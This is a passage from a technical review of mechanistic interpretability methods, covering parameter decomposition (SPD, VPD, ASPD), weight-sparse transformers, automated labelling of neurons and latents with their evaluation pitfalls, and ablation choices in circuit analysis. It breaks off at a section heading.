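APD was hard to extend. Each component needs as much memory as the entire network. The researcher also has to choose in advance how many components to keep per input, and APD found the right mechanisms only within a narrow range of settings. Its estimates of each component's contribution can also be inaccurate. Testing every combination of ablations would take far too many runs, so APD uses gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in a component. Gradients can poorly predict the effect of removing the component entirely. If an attention head gives nearly all its attention to one token, a tiny change to a component hardly affects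 that share and the gradient is close to zero, yet removing the component could redirect the attention completely.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) introduced a method, SPD, that addresses all three problems. SPD divides each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents of the form $UV^\top$, where $V$ is the direction the subcomponent reads from its input and $U$ is the direction it writes to its output. This saves a lot of memory, because a 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, while a rank-one subcomponent needs only 3,840 numbers. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so SPD can in principle separate mechanisms in superposition.

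SPD also replaces gradients with causal importance. A subcomponent is causally important on an input to the extent that it cannot be ablated without changing the network's output. Measuring this directly would again take too many runs, so SPD trains small networks to predict it. Each prediction $g$ is a number between 0 (freely removable) and 1 (needed in full). During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its $g$ and 1, then compares the resulting output with the original. If $g$ is too low for a subcomponent that matters, some of these random numbers will change the output. SPD also penalizes high values of $g$, because otherwise the safest prediction would be 1 for every subcomponent.

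SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy networks and in two harder ones on which APD had failed. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended SPD to small transformers. The paper also describes a parallel method, L3D, which looks for directions in the weights that reconstruct the network's gradients rather than the weights. But nobody had yet decomposed a full language model with SPD, and when the SPD team tried, they found failures that had not appeared in the toy networks.

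### How adversarial parameter decomposition works

Their next method is adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD (the initials APD were taken). It writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

The remainder $\Delta$ is whatever the subcomponents leave out, so the sum is exact by definition.

A separate network then predicts an importance $g_c$ for every subcomponent at every token. In SPD, each subcomponent had its own predictor, which received only how strongly that subcomponent responded to the input. VPD uses a single transformer that takes the inputs to all the decomposed matrices at once. Based on the dimensions the team lists, this transformer has about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the language model being decomposed. The predictions of when each subcomponent matters therefore come from a large network that nobody has interpreted, although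 VPD does test them by ablation.

To run those tests, VPD draws a mask $m_c$ for each subcomponent from the range $[g_c, 1]$ and builds an altered matrix:

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad W' = \sum_c m_c\,U_cV_c^\top + m_\Delta\,\Delta$$

Each $r_c$ lies between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays at full strength, and one with an importance of 0.3 can have any strength from 0.3 to 1. The remainder always has an importance of 0, so the network should work equally well with or without it.

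Training minimises a weighted sum of five loss terms:

| Loss term | What it measures | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | KL divergence from the original output when the $r_c$ are random | Makes unneeded subcomponents removable in typical combinations |
| Adversarial reconstruction | The same divergence when an optimiser picks the $r_c$ to do the most damage | Makes them removable in the worst combinations too |
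| Importance minimality | The sum of $g_c^p$ over subcomponents and tokens | Keeps few subcomponents in use at each token |
| Frequency minimality | How often each subcomponent is important, with an extra charge for frequent ones | Splits subcomponents that do several jobs |
| Remainder size | The squared entries of $\Delta$ | Makes the subcomponents add up to the weights on their own |

The adversarial and frequency terms are the main additions to SPD. Random masks measure average damage, but a rare combination can do far more damage than the average. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without the adversarial term, an optimiser could find permitted masks that made the network's output worse than random guessing.

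The frequency term is needed because one rank-one matrix can serve two unrelated mechanisms. Splitting it in two does not lower the importance penalty, since one half or the other is still needed just as often. If $s_c$ is the number of tokens in a batch on which subcomponent $c$ is fully important, the frequency term is proportional to

$$\sum_c s_c \log_2(1+s_c)$$

A subcomponent that is important on 1,000 tokens adds about 9,970 to this sum. Splitting it into two that are each important on 500 tokens reduces the total added to about 8,970.

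### VPD on a small language model

The team trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large public text collection. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of those parameters, and left the embedding and unembedding whole. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they started with, about 10,000 were still alive after training, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. The average token used 205 of these, or about 2%.

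How well the decomposed model predicts text depends heavily on which parts stay in:

| What stays in the model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| All subcomponents, with random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Each subcomponent scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
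| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it reached the same loss. The figure falls steeply because late training improves the loss only slightly, so even a 0.01 rise in loss lowers the figure by 18 percentage points.

The 82% figure is the least informative, because it involves every subcomponent and shows only that they nearly add up to the weights. The 12% figure is the one that matters for a short explanation of what happens at each token, because it comes from the 205 subcomponents alone. Bushnaq and colleagues consider 12% a good result compared with the 10% reported for a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4, since the autoencoder replaced one layer and VPD replaced every layer. They add that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally well, which may not be true.

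The clearest gain over earlier methods is in the attention layers. A head decides how much attention token $t$ pays to token $t'$ by multiplying a query from the one with a key from the other. Once the query and key matrices are sums of subcomponents, that score is a sum too. Leaving out the adjustment for position, it is

$$\text{score}_h(t,t') = \sum_{c,c'} (V_c\cdot x_t)\,(U^h_c\cdot U^h_{c'})\,(V_{c'}\cdot x_{t'})$$

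with $c$ running over query subcomponents and $c'$ over key subcomponents. A researcher can look at one pair at a time, even when it acts through several heads.

In the model's second layer, several heads attend to the previous token, one of them most strongly. The team traced this to a single pair of subcomponents with weights in every head, both important on more than 96% of tokens. Removing the pair's contribution from the attention scores eliminated the attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had it. Analysing each head separately would have split this one mechanism into several. Other subcomponents in the layer are more specialised, such as a key subcomponent that responds to the word "it" and a query subcomponent that responds to forms of "to be".

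VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. As the number of available subcomponents varied from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly every latent they had. The masks probably prevent splitting. If VPD divided one mechanism into many narrow versions, the masks would often switch on the supposedly unneeded versions together with the needed one, making the output wrong.

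VPD doesn't find the same subcomponents every time, even though their number is steady. The team repeated the decomposition with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart. The average cosine similarity was about 0.5 for the read and write directions separately and 0.28 for the whole rank-one matrices. Transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues care more about whether each decomposition is true to the network's mechanisms, and they suggest that many different ones may be equally good. If they're right, a single run can't establish that the subcomponents it finds are the network's own parts.

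Subcomponents are weights, so researchers can edit them directly. In an example they describe as cherry-picked, the team took a subcomponent that was active on the first character of emoticons and changed its write direction so that the model would complete them all as surprised faces. The edit worked, but fine-tuning the model on 947 examples with a standard method had fewer side effects on other text.

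### Comparison with transcoders

The team also replaced all four MLP layers at once, either with VPD's subcomponents or with transcoders, and measured how much the loss rose. It rose less with VPD for a given number of active parts, under all three ways of counting them. But the comparison favoured VPD because the team had trained it to preserve the model's final output, whereas they had trained the transcoders in the usual way, to match each layer's output separately.

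Training transcoders on the final output as well eliminated VPD's advantage. Transcoders with 16 active latents per layer then raised the loss by about 0.23, while VPD raised it by about 0.42.

These transcoders, however, were trained on clean activations from the original model. When each one instead received activations containing the errors of the transcoders before it, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained on activations with errors did badly on clean ones, which suggests that they had learned to compensate for one another's errors. That doesn't help explain the original layers. VPD's loss increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every arrangement. VPD is not more accurate than the transcoders under matched conditions, but its accuracy depends much less on the conditions.

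### Limits and an outside test

Rank is an imperfect measure of simplicity, although rank-one matrices are convenient units. Bushnaq and colleagues saw subcomponents that seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the input pointed along the read direction and another when it pointed the opposite way, which is partly why they added the frequency term. They also mention a theoretical network in which eight separate circuits add up to a single rank-one matrix. There is no general measure of a computation's simplicity yet, and they have no reason to think their substitutes are the best ones.

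Rank one can also be too small a unit. Each subcomponent lies inside one matrix, so a mechanism that spans several matrices (as the fact about the sky might) is split into several subcomponents. SPD left grouping them to future work. VPD has a clustering procedure that starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges groups when this shortens the description of which ones are active. But it groups subcomponents only by whether they are important at the same token. It could therefore miss, for example, that the query and key subcomponents of an induction head belong together, since they may never be important at the same position. The team did little to tune the procedure and seldom used it in their analysis, because most subcomponents made sense individually. In practice, VPD's results are about subcomponents, not the full parameter components that the theory describes.

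The method also depends on mechanisms being active at different times. *Linkpost: Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a forum post announcing VPD, concedes that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the network used all of them at every token.

The same post calls parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". That was optimistic given the available evidence. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September 2026 review, reports that the largest demonstrations used models with about $10^8$ parameters, one to three orders of magnitude fewer than the Gemma 2 models that already have public sets of dictionaries.

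In the same month, *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tested VPD on larger models, decomposing one matrix in each of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. To measure how coherent the components were, the team showed a language model four examples on which a component was active and one from a different component, and asked it to find the odd one out. In Gemma-2-2B, VPD's components scored 0.20, the same as guessing, while those from the team's own method, ASPD, scored 0.62. VPD's components were also redundant. The sets of tokens on which two components were active had an average overlap of 0.44, compared with 0.03 for ASPD.

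This result is not conclusive, because it comes from the designers of a competing method. VPD also needs a lot of tuning on each new model, so bad settings could explain a chance-level score. Still, Bushnaq and colleagues had found VPD about as coherent as ordinary transcoders on a similar test (after ignoring importances below 0.1), and that finding did not hold for a model some 30 times larger.

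Cao and colleagues blame the distance that the training signal has to travel. VPD judges each subcomponent by its effect on the model's final output, which may be many layers away. ASPD instead trains its components to reproduce the output of the matrix itself:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c^\top x)\,u_c \;\approx\; Wx$$

ASPD also ties each component to one latent of a sparse autoencoder trained at the same time, and switches the component on only when that latent is active. Adding this local objective to VPD made its components more interpretable and less redundant, but they were still worse than ASPD's.

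A drawback of ASPD is that it leaves out the losses VPD uses to make components add up to the weights and be removable, because the team found that including them had mixed or negative effects. The components then only have to reproduce the matrix's behavior on the training data, which is all that a transcoder does for an MLP layer. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their method. Coherent parts in a large model are valuable, but dropping those two requirements gives up much of the original reason for decomposing weights.

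### Training networks to be separable

All these methods assume that an ordinary network has sparse parts to find. A reader commenting on the VPD announcement questioned this, saying that things "don't seem very sparse" in transformers. Researchers who share that doubt can instead train a new network with sparsity built in.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers with most of their weights forced to zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons. The team also required about three quarters of the activations to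 be zero.

They trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (single neurons and single channels of the attention layers and the residual stream) that could still do the task when every other node was frozen at its average activation. The resulting circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from ordinary dense models that predicted text equally well. When they removed a circuit and kept the rest of the model, performance on that circuit's task dropped severely.

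The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP layer computes two values at the opening mark. The first is positive for either kind of mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. The four main components have only 41 connections in the whole network, 9 of which belong to this circuit. Because there are so few, the team hopes that researchers could find such circuits without starting from a task.

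Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If this account is right, the model should treat a long nested list as flat, because two open brackets among 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. The team lengthened the lists and found that the full model did fail this way. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which is some evidence that they use a similar procedure.

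These examples are favourable because Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits for their apparent simplicity. Each took a researcher about a day of work. Even the bracket circuit is more complicated than the summary. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts the team left out of their account have another 1,217. In circuits for harder tasks, some nodes still have several roles.

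For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider improves both, but the team struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of equal ability. The team thinks sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

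They therefore also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. The training aimed to make models that combined layers from both give the same output as the dense model. They then changed the sparse model's quotation-mark channel from double to single and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

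Like a transcoder, the sparse model may produce the same activations through a different computation than the original, and two successful edits can't rule that out. The sparse models are more convincing when they are studied for their own sake, because then there is no original to misrepresent.

A follow-up in July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examines single weights. It studies one of OpenAI's sparse models, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the dense language model Pythia-70M for comparison. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models were individually interpretable, far more than in the dense models. Zero weights need no explanation, so together with the interpretable weights they account for a large share of the network. But a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute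 differently to each, so an explanation that fits one circuit may not fit another.

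## Describing what a component does

A full description of a component covers both what activates it and what it causes later in the network, which can be quite different. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent that is active mainly on text about business and competition. Raising its activation makes the model more likely to write about war. The latent seems to promote "war" in business and social contexts, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". The label "business competition" would predict fairly well when the latent is active, but it would mislead readers about the latent's effect.

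Someone using a latent to detect a topic needs to know what activates it, while someone using it to change the model's behaviour needs to know what effects the latent has.

### Finding what activates a component

The most common way to describe a component is to run the network on a large collection of text or images, record the component's activation on each input, and look at the inputs with the highest values. This works for any component and requires no prior theory of what the component does. But it shows only that certain inputs correlate with high activations, and it leaves out what the component does at lower activations. Many researchers therefore also look at some inputs with lower activations.

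Attribution methods estimate which parts of an input were responsible for an activation. A simple version multiplies each input value $x_i$ by the gradient of the component's activation $a$:

$$\text{attribution}_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying $x_i$ by the gradient of the activation with respect to $x_i$ estimates how much the activation would fall if $x_i$ were zero. The estimate is exact only if the activation depends linearly on $x_i$. Removing part of the input and running the network again measures the effect directly, but it takes one run per part and can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that some gradient-based methods gave attributions that did not depend on the model.

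A third option is to synthesise an input, as Olah's group did for the dog head detector. Synthesis can separate what activates a component from what merely accompanies it in real pictures. It suits images better than text, because an optimiser can change a pixel slightly but not a word. Even for images, 2021 studies by Borowski et al. and Zimmermann et al. suggest that ordinary examples may help people more than synthesised ones.

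### Finding what a component causes

The logit lens is a cheap way to estimate a component's effect on a language model's output. It takes the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which the model uses only on the final residual stream, and applies it to a vector from the middle of the network. If a component writes the direction $v$ to the stream, the calculation is

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$$

where LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies just before unembedding. The largest entries of $w$ belong to the tokens that the component promotes most, and the lowest to those it suppresses most. The calculation takes a single matrix multiplication and no data.

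The logit lens measures only a component's direct effect on the output. It misses the effect of a component in an early layer that acts mainly by changing what later layers compute. The tuned lens adds a learned correction, which makes intermediate states easier to decode but makes the result a less reliable guide to how far the model's own computation has progressed.

In steering, a researcher holds a component's activation at a high value while the model generates text, then reads the result. This captures the component's indirect effects on the output as well as its direct ones. The right strength is hard to find, since a small increase may do nothing and a large one may produce nonsense. A component may also behave differently at an artificially high activation than at the levels it normally reaches.

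### Automated labelling, step by step

Nobody can label tens of thousands of latents by hand, so researchers give the work to language models. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI established the usual procedure in 2023, when they used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL:

1. Collect passages on which the component is active, and record its activation at each token.
2. Show these to a language model, the explainer, which proposes a short label.
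3. Give the label and a new set of passages to a second model, the scorer, which predicts where the component is active.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations to get a score.

The passages in step 3 have to be new, because otherwise a label could score well by fitting quirks of the examples that produced it. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare four ways of carrying out the last two steps:

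| Scheme | What the scorer does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation at every token | Correlation with the real activations |
| Detection | Decides whether each passage activates the component | How well its answers separate active from inactive passages |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether marked tokens within a passage fit the label | The same, for marked tokens |
| Purity | Rates how well natural passages match the label | Whether the strongest activations fall on matching passages |

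*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) includes the instructions for a fuzzing test. One label concerns American football positions, especially the tight end. The scorer is given a sentence with "tight end" marked, which fits the label, and another about football coaches with "about" and "men" marked, which does not. A scorer that relied only on the general topic would pass a detection test on these sentences but fail the fuzzing test.

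### Labels based on outputs

All four schemes test whether a label predicts activations, so a label can score perfectly without describing the component's effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore tested labels against both the inputs that activate a component and its effects on the model's output. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the component according to the label and five that should not. The label passed if the component's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the team steered the model with the component and with two others chosen at random. A judge then had to pick which of the three resulting sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

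One study compared ordinary labels, based on activating examples, with two kinds of output-based label. One kind came from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens in the logit lens. The other came from the tokens whose scores changed most when the researchers amplified the component on 32 short prompts. Ordinary labels usually did better on the input test and output-based labels on the output test, by up to 15–30%. For latents in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, the judge matched the ordinary label to the right texts 49% of the time and the logit lens label 57% of the time.

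Labels that used both kinds of evidence did best overall. The output-based methods also helped the team find inputs for some latents that had seemed dead, because the tokens a latent promotes can suggest which inputs to try. But the input test is lenient, so a label of "animals" for a component that responds only to dogs could pass if a few of the five sentences mentioned dogs.

### Agents and models that describe activations

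An explainer that works from a fixed set of passages cannot obtain new examples to decide between two possible labels. The research group Transluce partly addressed this for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by having a model propose several labels and keeping the one with the best simulation score. About 90% of the selected labels passed Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test, compared with 86% of labels from a single attempt.

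An agent is a language model that can call tools repeatedly, so it can propose a label, create inputs to test it, measure the component's activation and revise the label. In 2024, Shaham and colleagues described an agent that studied vision models by generating and editing test images.

The weakness of this approach is that the agent chooses the tests. Suppose a neuron responds to all cats, and the agent's first label is "black cats". If it then creates pictures of black cats and of dogs, every result will fit the label. Only a picture of a cat that isn't black would expose the mistake. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) identifies the same bias towards overly specific labels in all evaluations that rely only on generated inputs. An agent can reduce the bias by also checking which inputs in a natural dataset activate the neuron most strongly.

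Another approach is to have a language model describe activations directly. Patchscopes insert an activation from one run of a model into a second run, whose prompt encourages the model to express what the activation contains. LatentQA, which Barez and colleagues class as training an "activation verbaliser", fine-tunes a model to answer questions about activations. These methods describe an activation on a particular input, whereas a label is supposed to describe a component across all inputs.

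Like a probe, a verbaliser can give a correct answer for the wrong reason. If an activation encodes that a passage is about Paris, the verbaliser's output might include France because the verbaliser learned in training that Paris is in France, even if the original network never used that fact.

### The same direction with several meanings

Activating examples can look convincing and still suggest the wrong label. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google that represents each sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, the most activating sentences were about events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described characters taking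 objects out of pockets and bags.

To find out how common this was, the team showed people sets of ten sentences and asked whether each set had a pattern. The annotators did not know whether a set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or sentences picked at random:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets tested | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
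| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

A clear pattern in the examples that activate a direction most strongly is no evidence that the direction is one of the network's own units. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by the geometry of BERT's embedding space. BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, so the sentences farthest along any direction often come from the same neighbourhood and resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the farthest sentences come from a different neighbourhood for each dataset. The annotators' readiness to see patterns also contributed.

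Some directions did have a consistent meaning. In 23–30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four datasets, but that is far more than chance would produce. The experiment used one small model and whole-sentence vectors, so these percentages may not apply to sparse dictionary latents. Still, earlier results for SAEs with partly random directions suggest the problem is not limited to BERT.

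### Testing GPT-4's best labels

About 1,700 neurons in Bills and colleagues' study had labels with a simulation score of at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the labels of 300 of these neurons more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*.

Precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the neuron. It averaged 0.64, measured on generated sentences that contained what the label named. Recall is the share of activating inputs that fit the label. It averaged 0.50, measured on activating inputs found by searching a large body of text. For example, the neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56 and had a correlation of −0.1 with the original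 simulation score, so a higher simulation score did not indicate a better label among these top labels.

The original test missed the errors because it used only ten passages per neuron: the five that activated it most strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Passages containing "2001" would expose the mistake, but the neuron is inactive on them, so the test can include them only among the five random passages. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance of including at least one is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%.

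Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels identified neurons that affect the model's answers. They grouped neurons with similar labels, such as labels about numbers, and replaced their activations with values from another input (activation patching). On most tasks, this changed the model's answer about as often as patching the same number of random neurons. Patching neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words had much larger effects. The labels were therefore a poor way to find the neurons that affected the answers.

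Some labels were also too vague to test properly. More than 30% of the full set contained the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes cheese. Huang and colleagues suggest using a formal language instead, and *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses a structured language for its labels.

### Why rare components make labels look good

Precision is easy to overlook when a component is rarely active. Suppose a latent is active on 1% of tokens. Its label correctly flags 90% of these tokens and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, the counts are:

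| | Latent active | Latent inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flags the token | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Label does not flag it | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on active and inactive tokens, here 90% and 95%, so the label scores 92.5%. But only 900 of the 5,850 flagged tokens activate the latent, a precision of about 15%. In general, if a latent is active on a share $p$ of tokens, and the label flags a share $t$ of the active tokens and $f$ of the inactive ones,

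$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

Real latents are often active less frequently than this. In a dictionary with 73,728 latents and 160 active on each token, the average latent is active on about 0.2% of tokens. With the same two error rates, a label for such a latent would have a precision of only about 4%.

A test set that is half active and half inactive passages hides the problem. On such a set, the label in the example has a precision of 95%, and its correlation with the latent is 0.85, compared with 0.36 on ordinary text. Balanced sets are common. *Semantic Regexes*, for example, evaluates detection with 50 activating passages and 50 random ones. If a label wrongly flags one in 200 inactive passages, a sample of 50 random passages would contain no such error about 78% of the time. But if the latent activates on only 1% of passages, about a third of the label's flags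 would be wrong.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scores themselves for this weakness by corrupting the labels for a neuron's correct concept in two ways. In the missing labels test, they randomly removed the label from half of the examples that had it, which made the concept too specific. In the extra labels test, they doubled the number of labeled examples by adding random ones, which made the concept too general. A reliable score should fall in both cases. To pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001 for more than 90% of neurons.

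Of 18 scores for how well a label describes a component, only five clearly passed the tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union (the overlap between label and activation divided by their combined extent) and AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. Recall failed the extra labels test completely, because extra labels never reduce it. Many studies in effect measure recall when they ask people whether the top examples fit a label. Balanced accuracy detected the change in labels for only 54% of neurons.

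The base rate is again the reason. Suppose a concept is present in 0.1% of inputs, and a label that marks exactly those inputs is changed to also mark an equal number without the concept. Its balanced accuracy falls from 1 to 0.9995, while its F1 falls from 1 to 0.67. Correlation passed when the team used ordinary samples but failed when top activations made up half the sample, as they did when Bills and colleagues calculated their simulation score. Passing both tests is a minimum requirement, and Oikarinen and colleagues don't claim that it makes a score reliable in every respect. The tests also cover only what activates a component.

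### How much scores depend on the setup

Even a suitable score can depend heavily on how the researcher produces it. Van der Ben and colleagues scored about 250 latents in each of two models, changing one part of the procedure at a time: the text collection, the random draw of passages, the explainer or the wording of the label. They measured reliability as

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

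where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to stable differences between latents and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in a single latent's score when the procedure changes. They count values below 0.5 as poor.

In the smaller model, Pythia-160M, rewording the labels hardly affected simulation scores, which had a reliability of 0.86. With new passages from the same text collection, reliability was about zero, so a latent's score on one draw gave almost no information about its score on another. Detection was the most stable scheme overall, but its reliability in this test was only 0.18. Reliability is also low when latents differ little in quality, so not every score was necessarily far off, but it is unsafe to pick out the "most interpretable" latents from a single run. The ten highest-scoring latents on one general web collection overlapped with the ten highest-scoring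 on another less than chance would predict.

Average scores varied less, but the average simulation score in Pythia still ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four text collections. The random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%. Two papers may therefore report different averages for their SAEs mainly because their procedures differ.

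### A wrong label or a poor component

A low score can mean that the explainer missed a better label. Vision researchers can check for this when the labels are logical formulas, such as "(cat OR car) AND white", built from a fixed list of concepts. They use pictures in which people have marked where each concept appears, and look for the formula whose marked area best overlaps the area where a neuron is most active. There are too many formulas to try them all, so they usually use beam search, which keeps a few of the best short formulas and extends only those. This search can miss a concept that fits badly alone but well in combination.

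*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) introduced an algorithm that always finds the best formula up to a set length. In a dataset where concepts often overlap, beam search missed the best formula for 9% of neurons in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. In one case, it returned "(table OR sink) AND white", while the best formula was "(white AND table) OR sink", which also covers sinks of other colours.

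Where the two methods disagreed, the better formulas raised the average intersection over union only from 0.073 to 0.077 in the ResNet. Even for the best formulas, the overlap with the neuron's strongest activations was on average less than 8% of the combined area. A better search therefore cannot be the main remedy for these neurons. The list of concepts may lack the right one, or the neuron may have no short description.

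A polysemantic neuron is the clearest example of a component with no short description. Suppose the neuron for cat faces and car fronts responds to both equally often. The label "cat faces" has perfect precision but 50% recall, for an F1 score of 0.67. A broader label that covers both, such as "objects and animals", has perfect recall but very low precision. "Cat faces or car fronts" is accurate, but it is two descriptions. Similarly, an accurate description of the latent for words starting with S has to include the exception that it is inactive on "short".

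Researchers can get some evidence of whether a low score is due to the component or the explainer by allowing longer labels. If the score rises only when the label adds unrelated alternatives or exceptions, the fault is more likely in the component, and a better explainer will not fix it.

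## Testing descriptions by intervening on the network

Researchers test a description of what a component causes by changing the component's activation and comparing the network's new output with the predicted output. The strength of the test depends on which activation they substitute and how specific the prediction is.

### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If the text is "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. The paper measured performance by the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" before the scores are converted to probabilities. Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model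 gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

Their hypothesis is that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. They attributed this to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads:

| Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads and induction heads | Detect at the second "John" that the name is a repeat, and record where it first occurred |
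| S-inhibition heads | Bring this information to the end of the sentence and turn the name mover heads away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name when the name mover heads are missing |

The account covers only attention. The model can't do the task without the MLP layers after the first, but Wang and colleagues left the role of those layers to later work.

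### What to put in place of an activation

A researcher ablates a component by replacing its output with another value, and each choice of value tests a different claim. Suppose a component outputs 10 on some sentences and 12 on others, and later layers work properly only when they receive a value near 11.

| Ablation | Replacement | In the example | A large effect refutes the claim that |
|---|---|---|---|
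| Zero | 0 | 0 | the network works without the component's output |
| Mean | The average over a reference set of inputs | 11 | the behaviour does not depend on how the output varies across that set |
| Resampling | The component's value on another, randomly chosen input | 10 or 12 | the behaviour does not depend on which input produced the output |

Zero ablation would badly damage this network even if the difference between 10 and 12 did not matter. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used mean ablation instead. They averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, with no name repeated. This removes the information about which name is the repeat but keeps what the sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next. Their circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between two names, but not why it outputs a name rather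 than some other word.

A mean can also be a value that the network never normally produces. If a component is equally often +1 and −1, its mean is 0, and later layers may respond to 0 in ways that don't reveal how they usually operate. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) recommends resampling for this reason. When researchers call a component unimportant, they usually mean that it carries no relevant information about the current input. Resampling removes the component's information about that input while keeping its activation realistic. But if researchers resample many components from different inputs at once, the combination of activations may still be unrealistic.

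### Tracing information by patching

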